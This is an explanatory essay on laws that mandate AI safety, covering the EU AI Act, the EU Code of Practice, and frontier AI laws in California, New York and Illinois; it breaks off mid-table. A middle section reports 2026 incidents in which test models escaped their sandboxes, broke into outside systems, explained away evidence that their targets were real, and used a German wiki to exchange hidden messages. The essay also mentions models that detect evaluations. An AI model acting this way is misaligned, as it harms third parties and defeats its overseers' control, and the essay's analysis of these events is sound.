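# Legal mandates for safe AI development and deployment, and the kinds of law that can impose them

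## What a legal mandate is and what kinds of law can carry one

A legal mandate for AI safety is a duty, set by law and backed by a sanction or court order, to follow or avoid some practice when a company trains, tests, uses or releases an AI model. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Their makers already take many precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting severe risks from their models, in 2025. Most of this work remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

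The basic case for a legal mandate is that a company can rewrite a voluntary plan whenever it likes. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. People who accept the case for a mandate still disagree about which kind of law should impose it. The candidates are product safety law, disclosure statutes, approval before release, the powers of existing regulators, civil liability and criminal law.

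### From a treaty down to a fine

In the European Union, for example, testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release became a duty through a chain of legal instruments, each of which depends on the one above it. A capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, is dangerous in this sense if it could contribute to large-scale harm.

The EU's authority to make law starts with its founding treaties, which list the matters on which it may legislate. Lawyers call this power competence. In the United States, the Constitution divides the power to make law between Congress and the states, and a valid federal law can displace a state law, which is called preemption. A court can strike down a statute if the legislature lacked competence to pass it, even if the statute is sensible.

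The next level below treaties is the statute, such as the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act has a category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and places special duties on their providers, the companies that develop and supply them. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers must evaluate the model, deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and misuse. The Act therefore requires testing, but an engineer could not work from this requirement because the Act doesn't specify how long a test should last, who should run it, or what result should hold up a release.

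Regulators fill in some of this. For general-purpose models, the regulator is the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. The Commission can adopt binding acts where the statute allows them. It can also publish guidelines, which do not bind courts but show companies how it will interpret the law. Its July 2025 guidelines explain which companies count as providers and what the AI Office expects of them, including informal cooperation while a model is still in training (European Commission, 2025).

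The technical detail is one level further down, in codes and standards. A provider may sign a code of practice that the AI Office has judged adequate, and the Commission will then focus on whether the provider keeps to it. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is a stopgap until there are harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator must start by assuming that the company has met the duty, whereas signing the code brings no such presumption.

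At the bottom is the sanction. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model from the market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion the ceiling is €600 million. (The 7% that some news reports mention is the ceiling for the AI practices that the Act bans outright.)

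A legal duty can take effect before regulators have the power to enforce it. The testing duty has applied to providers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission stated in its guidelines that the duty was just as binding during that year. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A chain like this can be legally complete and still produce poor tests. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A provider could therefore run every test in the code and still release a model with undetected dangerous capabilities. The Commission has conceded part of the problem. It plans to take into account that there are still few outside evaluators for providers to rely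 on, and that their methods may be inconsistent.

### Kinds of duty and kinds of law

Under the European testing duty, a provider that skips the evaluation breaks the law even if its model never harms anyone. Civil liability lets an injured person sue for compensation, but nobody owes anything until harm has occurred and the claimant has shown who caused it. The prospect of a lawsuit may still push a company to test beforehand, and a court may treat a failure to test as carelessness, but the company decides how much testing is worth the money. The threat of damages is also a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Rules that apply before harm avoid this problem, but someone has to know in advance which precautions work.

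The law must also specify who has to comply. EU law distinguishes the provider of a model or system from the deployer, which uses a system in its work. A hospital that deploys an AI system can check how it performs on the hospital's own records. But it cannot find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, and it could not retrain the model if so. Duties to test for dangerous capabilities therefore fall on developers, while duties about particular uses, such as keeping a doctor in charge of a diagnosis, suit deployers better. A developer that runs its own model inside the company is both developer and deployer, and laws written for sales or public releases are hard to apply to that case.

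A legal mandate can impose a duty to act safely or a duty to disclose. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and keep to it, but they choose the tests that go into it. KQED reported that developers must also notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, rather than the public, of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A disclosure duty is easier to write, because legislators need not know what good testing looks like, and easier to meet, because a company can publish an undemanding framework and follow it.

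The six kinds of law combine these features differently:

| Kind of law | Who makes it | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety law | Legislature, with detail from regulators and standards bodies | Before a product reaches the market and while it stays there | Regulator; for general-purpose models in the EU, the AI Office |
| Disclosure statute | Legislature; so far mainly US states | At set moments, such as a release or an incident | State agency or attorney general |
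| Approval before release | Legislature, which hands the decision to an agency | Before training or release | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
| Existing regulators and consumer law | Legislature, in older statutes, and regulators | Mostly once a company markets a product or uses it in a regulated trade | Sector regulators, consumer agencies, attorneys general |
| Civil liability | Courts and legislature | After harm | Injured people, through the courts |
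| Criminal law | Legislature | After the offence, which may precede any harm | Prosecutors |

### The training-compute threshold

Laws aimed at frontier models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone knows what they can do. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

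For many language models a rule of thumb gives the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

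6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That puts it above the EU's threshold and below California's. Under the guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would put the figure between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds.

A model's parameter count alone does not determine whether its training compute reaches the 10^23 threshold. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22. In another, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Where the rule of thumb does not fit, a developer can instead calculate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually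 achieved.

The guidelines generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning as well as the main training run. They also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even data the developer discarded. They exclude safety evaluations, so more safety testing cannot push a model over the threshold. They also exclude the computation used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore comes to 2.7 × 10^24 operations, well under the EU's threshold, even if it gained much of its skill from a parent far above it. Only the computation used to generate the parent's outputs might be added to that total.

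Compute is thus a rough proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in part because, he argued, focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In Europe, critics say the threshold is outdated and will soon cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Under Article 51 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission is to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary.

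The compute threshold is defensible as a first filter, which is the only way the Act uses it, but it would be a poor sole test of which models are dangerous. A developer can estimate compute before training ends, and a regulator can check the estimate without running capability tests. Exceeding the EU's threshold also creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the category. The provider may argue that it does not, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold.

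### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models being tested at two leading companies had reached the open internet and attacked outside organisations. The companies were assessing how well the models could attack computer systems, a kind of test the AI Act requires, and had reduced or removed the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first victim to come forward. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

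On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its monitoring had raised an alarm on 19 July, and a day later its investigators connected the activity with the break-in. An update a week later added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, and that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services.

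On 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which dated the main intrusion to the days after 10 July and called the episode a "warning shot". It also disclosed what the July statement had left out: an internal team had noticed models gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed.

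OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and made the cases public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the access and might never have found out without its search.

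Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a mistake in the set-up. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did, and the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after a deeper analysis, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four.

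On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In early September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in May and used it to exchange messages. The researchers had found more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known for weeks, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The company then acknowledged the episode. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

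The break-ins that the two companies disclosed all took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. In early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the American state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, which is a separate question from whether anyone committed a crime.

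## The case for product safety law, as in the EU AI Act

The EU regulates machinery, toys and medical devices in a similar way. A manufacturer must make a product safe before selling it, show that it has done so, and remain responsible for the product afterwards. Supporters of the AI Act want AI to meet the same requirements. A company that buys an AI system relies on the maker to check what the buyer cannot inspect, just as the owner of a building relies on the maker of its lift. The maker can also correct a fault most cheaply before thousands of customers depend on the product.

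The European Commission also argues that common safety rules help the economy, because buyers who don't trust AI are slow to adopt it, and because companies couldn't sell one compliant product across the EU if every member state wrote its own rules. The Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows common rules for the single market. Companies from outside the EU must also comply if they put a system or model on the EU market.

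### From essential requirements to the CE marking

Product safety law starts with essential requirements, which state a result and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. EU machinery law, for instance, requires manufacturers to prevent contact with dangerous moving parts, but it doesn't say how far a guard should stand from a blade. Harmonised standards specify such distances. A manufacturer may depart from the standard, but it must then prove another way that its design meets the requirement.

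Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check of the design against the requirements. For many products it does this alone. For riskier ones, including most medical devices above the lowest risk class, it must involve a notified body. This is an independent testing organisation, often a private company, designated by a national authority. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets EU law. It is not a licence, and it does not require a public authority to have examined the product.

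Much of the public checking therefore happens after sale. National market surveillance authorities can take products off the shelves, test them and order repairs or a recall.

All this assumes that the manufacturer can say what the product is for. A scalpel and a bread knife are both sharp, but they need different tests because surgeons and cooks use them differently.

### What a high-risk system has to meet

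The AI Act applies the method to AI systems. A system is a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as a user interface. The Act calls a system high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is. It also lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, border control and exam marking. Most AI falls outside both groups. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all, according to its answers to common questions.

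The Act lists software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Article 9 requires its provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, here mainly the risk that the software will mark down women or older applicants. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a manager rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading further. It must remove risks through design where it can, and use safeguards and warnings only for those that remain.

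The provider must test the software before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Suppose the provider decides that the rejection rates for qualified male and female applicants may differ by at most two percentage points. If the software rejects 12% of qualified men and 17% of qualified women, the gap is five points, and the provider has to correct the software before selling it. The two-point limit is the provider's choice, since the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't put a number on it.

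The Act also requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that people can oversee it. A recruiter, for example, must be able to understand the software's limits, override a ranking and stop the system. The provider must also help users stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and to protect the system against errors and attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

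Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to be "as resilient as possible", which gives engineers little to measure against. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps, but they are late, and legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems as a result.

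Outside checks are also rarer than the comparison with medical devices suggests. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers of most listed systems, including hiring software, assess their own systems. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need outside assessment by a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside an already regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

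### The chapter added for general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, sorting AI systems into risk classes by their purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position, according to European Sources Online. The Council's text addressed general-purpose systems mainly by leaving the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements to them later. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become a mass product, and added duties for what it called foundation models. The negotiators' agreement of December 2023 gave general-purpose models their own chapter.

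Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models whose parameters anyone can download are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

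The duty to inform other companies connects this chapter with the rest of the Act. The firm selling the applicant-ranking software has to meet the high-risk requirements even if the software runs on another company's model, and it can hardly do so without knowing that model's weaknesses.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds the duties outlined earlier. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups them into evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking the model.

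According to Recital 114, which is explanatory and not binding, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first reaches the market, and manage its risks throughout its life. How this fits with the Act's exemption for research before release is disputed. The Commission supervises the providers itself, and the chapter does not provide for notified bodies or a CE marking for models.

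### What the Code of Practice asks

The Commission had independent experts write the code that spells out these four duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. In the central one, a company promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable under the criteria in the company's safety framework.

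Every signatory has to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also search for others. For each of the four, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then has to say what protections each tier requires, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* stresses that companies must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. This makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result in the week of a launch.

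The evaluations must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company must add a safety margin when it judges the results, because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities and users may bypass its safeguards. If the risk is still too high, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, and must also improve its protections and reassess it.

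Under the code, a company should at least be able to keep out attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Companies must also guard against insiders, including AI models, which might copy themselves out of secure storage. The executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development.

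After release, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

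The code also lets a company skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model that reached the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the code's process, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves effort on minor models, but it also lets a company measure a new model against an old one that is considered safe partly because nothing has gone wrong yet.

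The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. In a note on its enforcement powers, the Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed.

The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs the code. Under the code's preamble, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET says signing gives a company a presumption of conformity, but Article 53 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time, and any update to the code needs new signatures.

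### One model from notification to release

Suppose a signatory decides on 1 March 2027 to train the model from the earlier calculation, with 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the 10^25 threshold, so notice is due by 15 March. The signatory submits any argument that the model is an exception along with the notice.

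If the developer notifies on the last day, it has four more weeks under the code, until 12 April, to settle its safety framework. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company writing its first framework could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the code.

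Let training begin on 1 April and last 90 days at a steady pace. Each token takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so the run passes the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 tokens.

That is 28% of the way through training, or about 25 days in, so the framework is due about two weeks before the model crosses the threshold. During training, the developer runs quick automated tests at trigger points it has chosen, perhaps each time the compute doubles.

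The full assessment follows over the summer. Suppose that, under the framework, a model belongs in the second tier for biological risk if it raises novices' success on harmless stand-in laboratory tasks by 30 percentage points over novices with only a search engine. In a trial, the gain is 24 points. The framework's safety margin of 10 points brings this to 34, so the developer has to treat the model as second-tier. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, limits some functions to vetted users, and repeats the assessment with these protections in place. All the numbers are the developer's. The code requires the developer to justify them, but another signatory could choose a threshold of 40.

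The developer plans to release the model on 1 October. By then it must give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. The report must include all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can judge the tests for themselves. It must also include any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not having used one. If the AI Office regards the developer as acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, on 22 October, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The developer needs no approval to release, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

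After release, the developer has to monitor how people use the model and update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable. If the developer learns that the model played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must submit a first incident report within five days, further reports at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

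### A product with no fixed purpose

The main objection to this approach is that a general-purpose model has no fixed intended purpose, so there is nothing definite to certify. Article 9 can require thresholds suited to a system's purpose when the system has one, as hiring software does. But a general-purpose model may both write poems and search a company's network for security holes, and its maker cannot list all its uses, let alone test them. The model can also gain abilities after it is assessed, through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.

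One reply is that a legal duty can depend on what a model is able to do. Testers can investigate whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, even if they don't know what any customer wants it for. The Act takes this approach by defining systemic risk in terms of the capabilities of the most advanced models. EU law already classifies chemicals in a similar way, by intrinsic hazards such as toxicity, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. When another company builds hiring software on a model, that software does have a purpose, and the high-risk rules apply to it.

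The comparison with chemicals is only partly reassuring, because AI lacks the agreed tests that toxicologists use. A capability evaluation shows what a model did for a particular group of testers, which may be less than it can do, and the problem gets worse if the model detects that it is being tested. A safety margin helps only if someone can estimate how far the evaluation understates the model's capabilities.

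The other reply is that the law can regulate the company's process, including who decides on a release, on what evidence, and who can object. Medical device makers already need a quality management system as well as a safe device. The incidents of 2026 partly support this reply, because OpenAI resumed its tests even though one of its teams had already seen the warning signs. The code requires clear responsibility for risk and working internal channels, which are meant to prevent that kind of failure. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, and their models still broke into other organisations' systems. Signing did not produce a good enough process, at least before the Commission could impose fines.

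The objection therefore works against certification, but not against regulation as a whole. A CE marking on a frontier model would mean little, because nobody can yet write the essential requirements behind it in a form that a laboratory could check. But the law can still require a company to test for named dangers, set limits in advance, show the evidence to a regulator and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe, since none of these duties depends on the model having a fixed purpose. These duties do leave the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is not yet a harmonised standard for general-purpose models against which the AI Office could judge that decision.

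## The case for disclosure laws, as in California, New York and Illinois

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that legislators shouldn't write safety tests yet, because there are no agreed ones. They want the law to make companies publish their own safety plans and follow them, report serious incidents to the government, and leave employees free to warn of danger. Officials and outside researchers can then compare what the companies do, and a later legislature can make the better practices compulsory.

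This view responds to a dilemma about evidence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted an early edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to describe it. Precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. A disclosure law produces some of the evidence that legislators will need if the risks prove large, and its burden is comparatively light if they don't. Without such a law, a developer may be the only one who knows how its model performed on a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, and it can choose whether to tell anyone.

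### From voluntary commitments to SB 53

AI companies' first safety promises were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, with outside experts taking part, and share information about risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that defined the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

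California first tried to go well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have a safety protocol before they began training and to be able to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers.

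Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest models and wrote that the rules should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He agreed, though, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he convened experts to advise on what to do instead.

The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put its recommendations into law. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky models. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed even this narrower bill, and it was narrowed further before enactment. In July 2025 the bill still required companies to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, and the committee proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030. The final law doesn't require audits, and companies send their internal-use summaries confidentially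 to a state agency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

In the opening findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature explains why it did not leave disclosure to the companies. It found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

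### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law applies to all frontier developers, but most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for the law to cover its developer. If that developer and its affiliates had $300 million in revenue last year, it would have only the lighter set of duties.

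The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

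A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures the weights (the model's parameters) of unreleased models against theft. It must also cover how the developer manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

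When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report by the day of release. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

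A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

**Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

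- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed, which is one reason to doubt that the break-ins of 2026 qualified. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The public will therefore learn less from this part of the law than its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, might suggest.

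A frontier developer may not punish or gag an employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports made to newspapers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

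**Penalties.** A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, and the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be 600 times as high. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

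### What New York changed

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill's broad duties and lack of specificity. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

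The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, definition of an incident and ten framework topics as California's law, but its wording is a little stricter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

New York also gives companies much less time to report an incident. They must report it within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they can't postpone the deadline by prolonging their investigation. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. But the act has no whistleblower section.

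The larger difference is that New York is creating an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, without another vote in the legislature. According to a New York Law Journal article (2025) written when the law was signed, it would go no further in substance than California's. That is a fair description of the initial duties, but it gives too little weight to the office's power to add to them.

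### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

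Much of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the other two laws. It has New York's 72-hour deadline, penalties and registration requirement, and whistleblower rules like California's. It adds an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law,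 but it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy.

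The audit tests only whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework promises a test for biological risk before every release, the auditor can discover that the company skipped one. If the framework promises only one test a year and the company releases four models that year, the auditor can confirm that the company kept its promise but has no standard for failing it because it promised too little.

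| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
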